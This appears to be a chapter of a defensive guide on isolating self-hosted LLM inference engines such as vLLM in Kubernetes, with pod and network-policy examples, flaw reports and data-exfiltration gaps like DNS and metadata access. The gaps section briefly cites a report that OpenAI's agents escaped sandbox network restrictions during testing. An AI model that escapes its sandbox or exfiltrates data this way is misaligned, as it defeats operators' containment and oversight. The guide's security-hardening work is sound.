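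Giving the engine its own account doesn't protect its processes from each other. On Linux, a process can often read the environment variables of another process that runs under the same account, including any access tokens. The vLLM project therefore suggests separate accounts or containers for Ray's launching process and its workers if the operator trusts the workers less than the launching process. Even then, the project treats a whole Ray cluster as equally trusted, because anyone who can submit work to the cluster can run code on all its machines.

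Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, and container software usually gives root roughly a dozen of them. These often include `NET_RAW`, which lets a program send forged network packets. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw that could spread an attack from the primary machine of a deployment to the others. An attacker who doesn't control the primary machine could exploit the flaw by forging packets to redirect that machine's traffic. The engine needs none of these capabilities, so the operator can drop them all.

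Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. If the container includes a flawed program of this kind, an attacker with an ordinary account could use it to become root. Linux's no-new-privileges setting prevents this by stopping any program the engine starts from gaining rights the engine lacks. The operator can also leave such programs out of the image.

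### Files the engine can read or change

If the engine's program files and the weights are read-only, an attacker can't replace a Python library to run malicious code at the next start, as one of the test attacks described earlier did. The attacker also can't alter the stored weights, which other servers may load. But an attacker who controls the engine's process can still change the copy of the weights in its memory until the process restarts.

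Read-only access doesn't keep files secret. Before version 0.26.0, one of vLLM's components for images and audio ignored the operator's limits on which local files it could open. A request could make it read any file that the vLLM process could read, according to NixOS's security tracker. Leaving unrelated files out of the container protects them from such bugs.

Directories that the engine can write to need just as much care, because it may later load files there that someone has tampered with. vLLM doesn't check its cached files for changes before loading them, and some can contain code. llama.cpp can save the intermediate results of a conversation to a directory on disk. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* describes a flaw in builds b4882 to b9058 that let anyone who could write to that directory corrupt the engine's memory and possibly run code. Each engine should have its own writable directories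 that no other program or user can write to.

### Credentials and the GPU

By default, Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every pod (a group of containers it starts together). Programs in the pod can use the token to call the interface that controls the cluster. Some organisations give the default account broad permissions, so an attacker who steals the token may be able to read passwords or start new containers. A model server doesn't need to call that interface to answer requests, so the operator can disable the token with one line of configuration.

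The serving process doesn't need cloud credentials once the weights are on disk. The Kubernetes node, the machine that runs the pod, can attach the storage that holds the weights without giving the pod the storage credential. The operator also shouldn't link the pod to a cloud role. The pod may still be able to request the node's own credential from the cloud's metadata address, and only a network rule can prevent this.

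mistral.rs takes a strict approach to environment variables in its sandbox for Python code that a model writes. It removes every inherited variable and restores only ten harmless ones, such as the language setting and the list of program directories. It leaves out the Hugging Face token because model-written code could print the token as part of its answer, and blocking the network wouldn't stop that. The same is true of a compromised engine, which also controls the text that goes back to users.

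The engine should receive only the GPU it uses. When a pod requests one GPU, NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes normally adds the device file for that card and the shared control files. A privileged container gets every device on the node. Operators sometimes make a container privileged because it fixes a GPU error quickly, but this also turns off most of the restrictions in this section. The error is more likely to come from a missing device file or driver library than from a lack of root privileges.

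### Limits on memory, processes and time

Without a memory limit, one request can exhaust the memory of the whole machine. By default, vLLM lets a caller request up to 16,384 answers to one prompt, but it suggests a maximum such as 64 or 128 for public services. It also caps the size of images and recordings, because a small compressed file can expand to gigabytes. These caps have sometimes failed. In one flaw listed by vuln.today, loading the code for one family of image models turned off the image limit for the entire process.

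A memory limit on the container still works in such cases, because Linux kills a process in the container when the container reaches it. This protects other programs on the machine but not the model's users, who must wait for the engine to load again. An attacker who can repeat the request can keep the service offline until the operator blocks the sender. The limit also doesn't cover GPU memory, although this matters little if the engine has the whole card.

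A process limit prevents an attacker from starting so many processes that the machine can't run anything else. Linux counts threads towards this limit, and an engine can have hundreds, so the operator should measure the engine's peak thread count before setting the limit. mistral.rs allows 64 additional processes or threads for model-written Python, which would probably be too few for an engine.

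Time limits belong mainly in the gateway. mistral.rs stops model-written Python after 300 seconds of processor time, but an engine can't have a limit like that because it has to run for weeks. The gateway can cancel requests that take too long and cap the length of answers. It should also send a short test prompt every minute or so, because a health check can miss a stalled engine. According to vuln.today, a single request could permanently stall vLLM before version 0.31.0 while its health-check address kept reporting the server as healthy.

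### Deriving a system-call filter from traces

*Timeloops* (Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues, 2022) reports that Linux has about 350 system calls and that the default container filter blocks only 44 of them. Kubernetes may not apply this filter unless the pod or node configuration enables it. Turning it on is an easy first step because it rarely breaks a serving engine.

A tighter filter allows only the system calls that the engine makes. Suppose the law firm also wants to serve a language model that summarises contracts, using vLLM. On a test machine, it runs the exact engine, driver and model planned for production, and records the system calls of every process with a tracing tool. The recording has to cover loading, the engine's warm-up, ordinary requests and shutdown. The firm notes the phase in which each call occurs, much as MOAT does, and investigates any call that the default filter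 would block.

The recording includes only the calls made during the test, so the filter may later refuse a call caused by a rare but harmless event. The firm should therefore provoke such events during the test, including cancelled requests, a full disk, very long contracts, lost connections, shortages of GPU memory and malformed input.

Analysing the program's code avoids this problem but produces looser filters. In a comparison by Pancholi and colleagues, a leading code-analysis tool allowed 32.7% more calls than their method, which learns from a running service. Code analysis also works less well on interpreted languages such as Python, in which much of vLLM is written.

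Timeloops tries to correct a system call filter while the service runs. When the service makes a forbidden call, Timeloops stops it and sends the next request to a slower copy that checks for memory errors. If the copy makes the same call without a memory error, Timeloops adds the call to the list of allowed calls. This suits small web services that restart quickly, but it suits a language model much less because reloading the weights can take minutes.

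Timeloops could also approve calls that an attack made. Its memory checks wouldn't detect SGLang's template flaw, because the malicious Python runs without corrupting memory. The firm should have a person review each new call instead. It can send some production traffic to a server whose filter logs unexpected calls without refusing them, and turn on enforcement after several weeks without a new one.

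How a filter refuses a call also affects reliability. It can kill the process or return an error, and many libraries can recover from an error. For example, some versions of Linux's standard C library try the newer `clone3` call when creating a thread, and switch to an older call if the error is "doesn't exist". If the error is "permission denied", thread creation fails. Returning "doesn't exist" is a good default for unfamiliar calls, although it can hide an attack unless the system also logs the refusal. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it updates the engine, driver or system libraries.

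### Tightening the filter after loading

The most useful system call to block after loading is `exec`, which runs a different program. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains that container software installs the filter before it uses `exec` to start the application. The filter therefore has to allow `exec`, and usually keeps allowing it for as long as the container runs.

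A process can add a second filter later. Linux applies the strictest rule among the process's filters, and none of them can be removed while the process is running. The law firm can change vLLM's start-up code so that each process blocks `exec` once the model has loaded and the warm-up has finished. Each process has to install this filter itself, because a filter covers only the process that installs it and any processes it starts afterwards.

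Blocking `exec` would have helped with the image-loader flaw that vLLM fixed in 0.32.0. vLLM could pass a disguised file to Ghostscript, a separate program for printing formats, and an old flaw in Ghostscript allowed the attack. Without `exec`, vLLM couldn't have started Ghostscript. Leaving Ghostscript out of the container image would also have worked, and is simpler. Neither measure stops an attacker whose code runs inside the engine's process, but both make it harder for the attacker to use ready-made tools.

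Because seccomp filters can only become stricter, the loading phase's filter must also allow every system call that the serving phase needs. Jia and colleagues built a version of seccomp that tracks the current phase, which reduced the calls available in the early phase by up to 55.4%. It requires a modified Linux kernel, and modifying the kernel isn't worthwhile for most operators who load weights-only files, because hostile users can send requests only after loading has finished.

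### File rules with Landlock and AppArmor

Seccomp can't apply different rules to different files, because it receives only the memory address of a file's name. It doesn't read the name at that address, since the program could change it after the check. Landlock and AppArmor, two other Linux features, can restrict access to particular files.

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. mistral.rs uses it on Linux 5.13 or later to let model-written Python read system libraries and write only to its own working directory. The restrictions don't affect files that are already open, so an engine could load the weights and then give up access to their directory. A Kubernetes pod specification has no setting for Landlock, so the engine or a small program that starts it must apply the rules.

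With AppArmor, an administrator writes a profile and installs it on the node. The profile can specify which programs the engine may run and which files it may open. For example, it can allow Python and the compilers that vLLM needs but refuse a command shell. AppArmor is the easier choice if the nodes already use it, as Ubuntu nodes do by default. Nodes based on Red Hat's systems use SELinux for the same purpose.

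If a container holds only the engine and its weights, these rules add less protection than the read-only file system does. They are more useful when the engine must share a directory with another program, or when the image contains tools that the operator can't remove.

An operator should also confirm that each layer is active. In its default mode, mistral.rs runs without some protections if the machine doesn't support them, and it skips one form of memory and process limit without a warning. In its stricter mode, it doesn't start unless file isolation is active, along with any network isolation that the operator requested.

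### What these restrictions break

Compilation causes the most trouble. vLLM and PyTorch speed up a model by generating GPU kernels, which are small programs for the graphics chip, unrelated to the operating system's kernel. They do this during start-up, sometimes by running a compiler, and load some of the results as ordinary program libraries. The engine may fail to start if the whole file system is read-only, or if the cache directory is writable but Linux blocks the execution of files in it.

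The narrowest exception is one private cache directory with a size limit, from which the engine can execute files. A Kubernetes temporary volume works well because each new pod gets an empty one. The volume keeps its contents if only the container restarts, so code that an attacker put in the cache could run again. After a suspected attack, the operator should delete the whole pod.

An operator can avoid the exception by compiling the kernels in a trusted build environment on the same type of GPU and supplying them as a read-only cache. This also removes the need for a compiler in production. But an engine update or a new input size may require a kernel that isn't in the cache, so the operator has to test the cache with every release. A writable cache is more practical for most organisations.

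Serving a model on several GPUs requires shared memory, which lets processes exchange data without copying it through files. Containers often get only 64 megabytes of it, which may cause the engine to crash or hang. The operator should give the pod its own memory-backed volume at `/dev/shm`, with a size limit based on tests. This volume counts towards the pod's memory limit. Another common remedy is to give the container access to the host's shared memory, but that also exposes the container to other programs on the host.

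vLLM also has an optional shared-memory cache for images and other media, which operators should leave off unless they need it. On servers that split request processing between machines, according to vuln.today, a caller could use that cache to run Python in a worker before version 0.32.0.

Profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, need rights that a production engine shouldn't have. By default, NVIDIA lets only administrators read the GPU's hardware counters, and some tools also need system calls that can inspect other processes. The vLLM project advises against ever enabling its profiling endpoints in production. An operator can instead profile a temporary copy of the pod on a separate node, using invented prompts and adding only the capability the profiler requires, then delete the copy.

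### A pod specification for one GPU

The law firm's summarising model has eight billion weights of two bytes each, totalling 16 gigabytes. The firm runs it on a Kubernetes node that is a virtual machine with one GPU. In the specification below, lines without a comment only group the lines under them.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1                           # Version of the Kubernetes format for pods
kind: Pod                                # Starts one group of containers
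metadata:
  name: contract-summariser              # Identifies the model in logs
  namespace: imported-models             # Keeps it apart from other applications
  labels:
    app: contract-summariser             # Lets network rules select this pod
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false    # No credential for controlling the cluster
  enableServiceLinks: false              # No list of other services in the environment
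  nodeSelector:
    pool: imported-models                # Uses only nodes reserved for imported models
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true                   # Refuses to start the engine as root
    runAsUser: 10001                     # An account with no other purpose
    runAsGroup: 10001                    # Avoids root's group, the usual default
    seccompProfile:
      type: Localhost                    # Uses the firm's filter, not the general one
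      localhostProfile: vllm-0.32.0.json # Filter tested with this engine version
    appArmorProfile:
      type: Localhost                    # Uses a profile installed on the node
      localhostProfile: vllm-engine      # Limits files and the programs it can run
  containers:
  - name: engine                         # The only long-running container in the pod
    image: registry.firm.example/vllm@sha256:<hash>  # In-house image, fixed by its hash
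    command: ["vllm", "serve", "/model"] # Loads local files, so needs no download
    args: ["--max-model-len", "16384"]   # Bounds the work and memory for one request
    env:
    - {name: HOME, value: /cache}        # Sends libraries' stray files to the cache
    - {name: VLLM_CACHE_ROOT, value: /cache/vllm}  # Puts compiled kernels there too
    - {name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE, value: "1"} # Makes a missing file an error, not a download
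    - {name: VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES, value: "64"}    # Caps the answers per request
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false    # Programs it starts can't gain extra rights
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true       # An attacker can't alter the engine's files
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]                    # Removes root's separate powers
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 1                # Provides one GPU and no others
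        memory: 32Gi                     # Measured loading peak plus a margin
        cpu: "8"                         # Leaves processor time for the node
        ephemeral-storage: 12Gi          # Stops logs and caches from filling the disk
    startupProbe:
      httpGet: {path: /health, port: 8000}  # Checks whether loading has finished
      periodSeconds: 10                  # Repeats the check every ten seconds
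      failureThreshold: 60               # Allows about ten minutes to load
    livenessProbe:
      httpGet: {path: /health, port: 8000}  # Detects an engine that has crashed
      periodSeconds: 10                  # Checks throughout the engine's life
      failureThreshold: 3                # Restarts it after three failures
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: model, mountPath: /model, readOnly: true}  # Prevents changes to weights
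    - {name: cache, mountPath: /cache}   # Exception for run-time compilation
    - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}       # Temporary files and local sockets
  volumes:
  - name: model                          # Storage for the approved files
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: summariser-v3           # Selects one fixed version of the model
      readOnly: true                     # Attaches the storage itself as read-only
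  - name: cache                          # Private to this pod
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 8Gi}           # Starts empty and can't grow without limit
  - name: tmp                            # Keeps other temporary files out of the cache
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 2Gi}           # Needs much less space
```

Two of these lines also prevent ordinary faults. The firm's image defines a named account with the number 10001, because some Python libraries fail if an account number has no name. The `enableServiceLinks` line stops Kubernetes from creating environment variables named after each service. A service called `vllm` would otherwise produce one called `VLLM_PORT`, which the engine would read as its own setting.

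The pod has no volume at `/dev/shm`, since a model on one GPU usually works with the default amount of shared memory. The specification also omits the short-lived container that checks the firm's signed manifest before the engine starts. That container needs the public key and read access to the model, and should otherwise have the same restrictions.

Some restrictions have to be set outside the pod specification. The node setting `podPidsLimit` limits the number of processes per pod. The administrator must also install the seccomp and AppArmor profiles on every node that might run the model. Network rules are separate Kubernetes objects, and without them this pod can usually connect to other machines.

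Someone may later remove a security setting from a pod's configuration to fix an unrelated problem. To guard against this, an administrator can apply Kubernetes' built-in `restricted` policy to the whole namespace. It rejects pods that could run as root, gain extra rights, keep the default capabilities or run without a seccomp filter. It doesn't require a read-only file system, a memory limit or the removal of the service-account token, so the firm needs its own check for those.

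## Filtering outbound network traffic

The law firm's summarising model has to read client contracts, even when it runs with few privileges. Without network rules, an attacker who has taken over its engine can send those contracts to almost any machine. A model that runs on one machine needs no outbound connections, so the firm can usually block them all. Most of the work is finding out what the software tries to contact and closing the routes that a simple firewall rule misses.

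### Running the engine without a network

The design that needs the least trust gives the engine no network access. According to Docker's *None network driver*, a container started with `--network none` has only a loopback device, which carries traffic between programs inside the container. gVisor's *Networking* describes an equivalent setting for its sandbox. The operator doesn't depend on a correct firewall rule, because packets have no interface to leave through.

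The gateway reaches the engine through a Unix domain socket, a file that lets two programs on the same machine exchange data. The operator puts the socket in an otherwise empty directory and shares that directory with both programs. In vLLM, the `--uds` option sets the socket's path and makes the engine ignore its host and port settings. llama.cpp's server uses a Unix socket if its listening address ends in `.sock`, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page. The gateway writes the question to the socket and reads the answer from it, and users notice no difference.

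This design also blocks one way into the engine. PyTorch's distributed features, which vLLM can use even on a single machine, may open a port that listens on every network interface. If loopback is the only interface, no other machine can reach that port. However, Docker sets up no IPv6 loopback address in such a container, so a library that requires IPv6 will fail.

Several companies document similar arrangements. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* describes how to download a model for the company's packaged inference services on a connected machine, then run it on an isolated machine with no outbound access or access keys. GitLab gives instructions for running vLLM offline as part of its coding assistant. The operator copies over the weights, vLLM's container image and the images of two supporting programs.

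Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, runs engines such as vLLM in a gVisor sandbox where they can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy. The company considers it impractical to review the engines regularly because their developers update them so often. This is the vendor's description, so it shows that the design is practical but provides little evidence of how well it resists an attack.

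A Unix socket normally works only between programs that share a kernel. If the engine runs in its own virtual machine, the operator has to put the gateway or a small relay inside that machine too. Kubernetes is also awkward, because it gives every pod a network interface that all the pod's containers share. An engine in the same pod as the gateway would have the gateway's network access.

gVisor has an experimental feature that offers a compromise. The sandbox keeps a network interface, but gVisor passes its packets through a Unix socket to a separate program, which decides what to forward. If that program isn't listening when the sandbox starts, gVisor refuses to create the sandbox. Any additional network interface bypasses the program, so the sandbox should have only one.

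### Denying outbound connections by default

Most operators keep an ordinary network interface and use a firewall to block every connection the engine tries to open. The firewall allows only the gateway to connect to the engine. This setup suits Kubernetes and also works with a virtual machine, but it depends on the firewall rules being correct and active.

The engine can still respond to requests because most firewalls track connections. When the gateway contacts the engine, the firewall checks the first packet against its inbound rules and records both machines' addresses and port numbers. The engine's reply has the same addresses and ports in reverse, so the firewall matches it to the record and lets it through. If the engine tries to start a connection of its own, the firewall finds no matching record, checks its outbound rules and blocks the attempt.

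The engine therefore needs no outbound rule for its answers, and adding one would only create an opening. The gateway needs permission to connect to the engine if its own outbound traffic is also restricted. Some cloud networks have an older type of filter that doesn't track connections and so needs an explicit rule for replies, which the operator should limit to the gateway's address.

An attacker who controls the engine can now send data only over connections that the gateway has opened, for example by hiding it in answers.

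### What inference software tries to contact

Inference software contacts more outside services than its users might expect. The table lists the usual ones, the setting that stops the software from contacting each, and an internal substitute.

| Contact | When | Setting | Internal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, for model files | Start-up | `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` and a local path; `--offline` in llama.cpp | Approved copy from the firm's registry |
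| Hugging Face, for the publisher's code | Loading | `trust_remote_code` left off | Reviewed code in the engine's image |
| Sources of compiled GPU kernels | Start-up or first use | Depends on the library | Kernels in the image or a prepared cache |
| Usage statistics servers | Start-up and at intervals | `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` for vLLM and Hugging Face | None needed |
| Addresses of pictures, audio or video | During requests | `--allowed-media-domains` | Files fetched by the gateway |
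| Monitoring systems | Continuously | Export of traces left off | Metrics collected through the gateway |
| Other GPU machines | Continuously, for models spread over several | None, since the model needs them | Isolated network for those machines |
| Tool servers | When the model requests a tool | No tool server configured, the default | Tools in a separate sandbox |

These settings don't stop an attacker, because a compromised engine can ignore them. They are still useful alongside a firewall because they prevent delays and crashes when the firewall refuses a connection. They also keep routine traffic out of the firewall's log, so the remaining refused connections deserve investigation.

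#### Models and kernels

According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the library's download function checks online for a newer version of a model even when the latest one is already on disk. If the site doesn't respond, the library waits ten seconds by default before using the stored copy. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, which the law firm's pod specification already includes, also skips this check. Offline mode turns on only if the variable is set to `1`, `ON`, `YES` or `TRUE`. Any other value, such as `enabled`, leaves it off without a warning.

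Operators should also start vLLM with the path of a local model directory. In *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a user without internet access got an error because vLLM couldn't retrieve a model's list of files. The advice was to use a local path as well as the offline variable. llama.cpp has several shortcuts that can download weights, such as `--gpt-oss-20b-default`. Its `--offline` option prevents network access.

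GPU kernels are harder to control with a setting. FlashInfer, a kernel library that vLLM can use, compiles some kernels at start-up and can download others. In another forum discussion, *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, compilation failed because a header file was missing, and the reply was that vLLM had no documented way to avoid compiling. The simplest solution is to run the finished image with no network access on the same type of GPU as in production, send it typical requests, and add anything missing to the image.

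#### Usage statistics

vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* explains that the engine sends anonymous usage data by default. The example record gives the cloud provider, the processor and GPU types, the amount of memory, the model's architecture and the vLLM version, but no questions or answers. vLLM's source code repeats a shorter report every ten minutes. The default destination is `stats.vllm.ai`, according to nm-vllm's *Environment Variables*, the documentation of a modified version of vLLM that turns the reports off.

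This data isn't very sensitive, although the engine's version could help an attacker choose an exploit. A better reason to turn the reports off is that a blocked engine would otherwise add at least 144 refused connections to the firewall log every day. `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` turns off both vLLM's reports and the usage data that Hugging Face's Python libraries collect, so the law firm adds one line to its pod specification:

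```yaml
- {name: DO_NOT_TRACK, value: "1"}   # No usage reports from vLLM or Hugging Face
```

Other programs have their own settings for usage reporting. Ray's *Usage Stats Collection* states that Ray has collected usage data by default since version 1.13, and operators can turn this off with `RAY_USAGE_STATS_ENABLED=0`. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a `--usage-stats` option for the company's own engine, Text Generation Inference. The document's example report includes the GPU model and driver version.

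#### Pictures, metrics and other machines

vLLM's list of permitted media sites needs a network rule behind it. According to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, limiting which local files vLLM could open didn't stop users from directing it to internal services, because that setting doesn't cover network addresses. The vLLM project recommended the list of permitted sites as the fix, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* records a later flaw in the function that applies it. An attacker could use that flaw to reach the management interface of llm-d, a system for running vLLM on a cluster, and falsify its load figures.

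Having the gateway fetch pictures is safer than having the engine do it. The gateway can check the address and the file's size, then send the picture's contents to the engine in the request, so the engine needs no outbound access for this. The risk moves to the gateway, which must refuse internal addresses and check the destination again after every redirect. If the engine has to fetch pictures, the operator should also set `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`, because a permitted site could otherwise redirect the engine to an address outside the list.

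Metrics usually need no outbound rule, because Prometheus, a common monitoring system, connects to the engine and receives them in the reply. But vLLM publishes metrics on the same port as `/pause` and `/update_weights`, so a network rule that admits the monitoring system to that port also lets it use those addresses. The gateway can prevent this by limiting the monitoring system to `/metrics`. The engine sends out detailed request traces itself, so the operator should leave them off in production.

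A model spread over several machines needs a filtering exception for traffic between them. vLLM recommends setting `VLLM_HOST_IP` to a specific address and opening only the necessary ports. Encrypting this traffic requires separate software. The machines often have a second, faster network card, which the firewall rules for the ordinary card may not cover.

Tools can undo all of these restrictions. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python code in a Docker container. vLLM warns that this container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach internal services, even though the engine can't. llama.cpp's experimental tools include one that runs shell commands, and its manual tells users not to enable these tools in untrusted environments.

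### What each filter can inspect

A filter can only enforce distinctions that it can detect in the traffic. An address rule can distinguish the gateway from the customer database, but not a download from an upload on the same website.

| Filter | What it can inspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address rules | Addresses, ports and protocol | Many websites can share one address |
| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | The same, plus labels on pods and namespaces | Has no effect without a suitable network plugin |
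| Rules by domain name | The name a program looks up or requests | A permitted name doesn't prove where the data goes |
| Proxy without TLS inspection | Site name, timing and amount of data | The content stays encrypted |
| Proxy with TLS inspection | Full web address, type of request and content | The proxy can read everything, including passwords |

Rules that filter by IP address work well for internal services, whose addresses the operator controls, but badly for public websites, which change addresses and often share them with thousands of unrelated sites.

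A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can select pods by label, so it keeps working when a pod restarts with a new address. Kubernetes stores the policy but relies on a network plugin to enforce it. Tigera's *Get started with Kubernetes network policy* names the company's own product, Calico, as one such plugin. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, creating a policy has no effect if the cluster's plugin doesn't support it. The cluster still accepts the policy, so an administrator can write correct rules and have unfiltered traffic. The standard policy also can't filter by domain name or log blocked connections, though some plugins add these features.

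Domain name filters usually work in one of two ways. Some watch name lookups and allow connections to the addresses returned, which also allows traffic to any other sites at those addresses. Others read the site name that most programs send at the start of an encrypted connection. A compromised engine can send a false name, so this check is less reliable against an attacker than with uncompromised software.

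A proxy is a separate program that makes connections for other programs. If the engine can connect only to the proxy, the proxy looks up the requested name and chooses the address itself. This makes a false name much less useful, and the engine no longer needs to look up names. Web traffic normally uses TLS encryption, so the proxy can see how much data passes but not what it contains.

With TLS inspection, the proxy decrypts, checks and re-encrypts each connection. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate on every machine that uses it, and some programs reject the certificate. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to those machines. TLS inspection therefore makes little sense for a serving process that doesn't need to reach any websites. It is more useful for the download host, where the proxy can allow downloads from one Hugging Face repository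 and block everything else.

### A policy for the law firm's models

The firm creates two policies. One blocks all connections to and from every pod in the namespace for imported models, and the other lets the gateway reach the summariser.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: imported-models         # Same namespace as the summariser's pod
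spec:
  podSelector: {}                    # Covers every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]     # No rules follow, so nothing can connect
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-to-summariser
  namespace: imported-models
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: contract-summariser}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]             # Allows nothing outbound
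  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
      podSelector:                   # No dash here: both conditions must hold
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}    # The engine's port and no other
```

The second `podSelector` has no dash before it because a dash would make the policy admit every pod in the gateway's namespace, and also any pod in the models' own namespace that has the gateway's label.

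The health checks in the pod specification still work, because Kubernetes always permits connections from the node a pod runs on. The node also downloads the container image and attaches the storage, so the pod's policies don't interfere with either. The policies do apply to the short-lived container that checks the firm's signed manifest, so the firm puts the public key in that container's image.

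Kubernetes network policies can only add permissions. If someone later creates a policy that allows all outbound traffic from the namespace, `deny-all` stays in place but no longer blocks that traffic. The firm should therefore restrict who can create network policies there and review them all together.

The firm also has to create the policies before the pods, because a pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while. If the firm tightens a policy later, whether existing connections are closed depends on the plugin, so the firm should restart the affected pods. Most plugins do not apply these policies to pods that use the node's own network.

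Later the firm adds a model that reads scanned contracts. Its document system supplies each page as a web address, and the firm can't yet change the gateway to fetch the pages. It gives this one model an exception:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: scan-reader-to-page-server
  namespace: imported-models
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: scan-reader}  # The summariser gains nothing from this
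  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: documents}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: page-server}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}    # The port on which the page server listens
```

The engine still can't look up the page server's name, because `deny-all` blocks name lookups too. The firm therefore maps the name to a fixed address in the pod's `hostAliases` setting. It also adds the page server to vLLM's list of permitted media sites. The page server should return only pages that the user may see, and it shouldn't accept uploads or have internet access.

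The NSA and its partner agencies recommend being able to cut all inbound connections to a model during a major incident. Under these policies, the summariser's only outside connections come from the gateway, so the firm can isolate it by deleting the gateway's policy and closing the open connections at the gateway.

### Gaps in a default-deny policy

A default-deny policy blocks the obvious routes out, but data can still leave through services that the policy permits or doesn't cover. Even a leading developer can miss such gaps. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend* (2026) that OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions more than once that year during testing and training.

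#### DNS

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as `huggingface.co` into addresses. Many programs fail without it, so administrators often add an exception for the cluster's DNS server soon after they block outbound traffic. That server forwards unfamiliar names to servers on the internet. A compromised engine can therefore send data to whoever runs a domain by putting the data in the names it looks up.

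A text-generation engine with local files needs no DNS, so the best defence is to leave out the DNS exception. If an engine does need to resolve names, the operator can give it a DNS server that answers for a few internal names and forwards nothing. In clusters that run a DNS cache on each node, lookups may still work despite the default-deny policy, because Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and its node.

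#### The cloud metadata address

A default-deny policy normally blocks the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, and so protects the node's cloud credentials. But some clouds run the metadata service on the node itself, where the same exception for node traffic may apply. The operator should add a rule to the node's own firewall and give the node as few cloud permissions as possible. On Amazon's cloud, the operator can also limit the metadata service's replies to one network hop, which usually keeps them from reaching a container.

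#### IPv6

A machine often has both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. Traditional Linux firewalls keep separate rules for the two, so an operator can block every IPv4 destination and leave IPv6 open. An empty default-deny policy in Kubernetes should cover both, but handwritten rules on the node may not. If nothing needs IPv6, the easiest solution is to turn it off for the models' network. Otherwise the operator needs matching rules for both, including one for the metadata service, which Amazon's cloud can also offer at an IPv6 address.

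#### Internal services with internet access

If an operator lets the engine reach an internal service that has internet access, that service may pass data out of the company, even if it seems trustworthy. A company's general web proxy is the clearest example. A less obvious one is a model registry that fetches missing models from Hugging Face, since it also forwards requests for invented model names, which can contain data. Log collectors and chat systems can create the same problem.

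Imported models should have their own copies of any services that can forward requests to the internet, and those copies should have no internet access. If the firm has to share a service, it should require the service to identify each caller and refuse to forward anything for the imported models. Network rules can't single out the models' forwarded requests, because the outbound connection comes from the service.

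#### Permitted sites that accept uploads

A site that supplies models or pictures may also accept uploads from anyone with an account. If an operator permits `huggingface.co` so that an engine can download its model, an attacker can use the same permission to upload files to their own repository. vLLM's example of a media allowlist includes `github.com`, which also accepts uploads. Including it may be acceptable in vLLM, which uses the list only to fetch media, but would be a poor choice for a firewall.

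The operator can avoid the problem by bringing files in through a separate download host. If a machine needs direct access to such a site, a proxy with TLS inspection can allow downloads of specific files and block uploads. The proxy should also remove any access token that the operator didn't issue.

#### Log entries that reveal a failure

A refused connection in the firewall log shows that the defence worked, but the entries below suggest that data or a credential has already got out.

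| Gap | Log | Entry that reveals a failure |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | The DNS server's query log | A forwarded lookup from an imported model, especially many long names under one domain |
| Metadata address | The cloud provider's audit log | Use of the node's credential from an unfamiliar address or for an unusual action |
| IPv6 | The network's connection log | An accepted connection from a model's node to an unapproved IPv6 address |
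| Internal services | The service's own outbound log | A request to an outside site on behalf of an imported model |
| Sites that accept uploads | The proxy's log | An upload, or a connection that sent more data than it received |

DNS is probably the easiest of these to catch. If each lookup carries 100 bytes, sending out a 10-megabyte file takes about 100,000 lookups, while a working engine with local files makes almost none. Internal services are harder because many of them don't record the original caller, so the operator should check whether they do before relying on their logs.

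Clusters often replace a pod's address with its node's address when traffic leaves the cluster, so an outside log may show only the node's address. The law firm has reserved certain nodes for imported models, which makes these entries easier to interpret.

### What a rate cap achieves

A rate cap limits how fast data can leave, whatever its destination. gVisor can apply one to each sandbox with a method called a token bucket. The operator sets a steady rate *r* in bytes per second and a burst size *b* in bytes. After a quiet period, *b* bytes can leave at full speed, and the rest leaves at the steady rate. Sending *S* bytes, if *S* is larger than *b*, therefore takes about

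*t* = (*S* − *b*) / *r*

seconds. The table ignores the burst, which makes little difference for large files.

| Data | 12.5 MB/s | 1 MB/s | 20 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer file, 10 MB | 0.8 seconds | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |
| The firm's summarising model, 16 GB | 21 minutes | 4.4 hours | 9 days |
| Fine-tuned model, 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 39 hours | 81 days |

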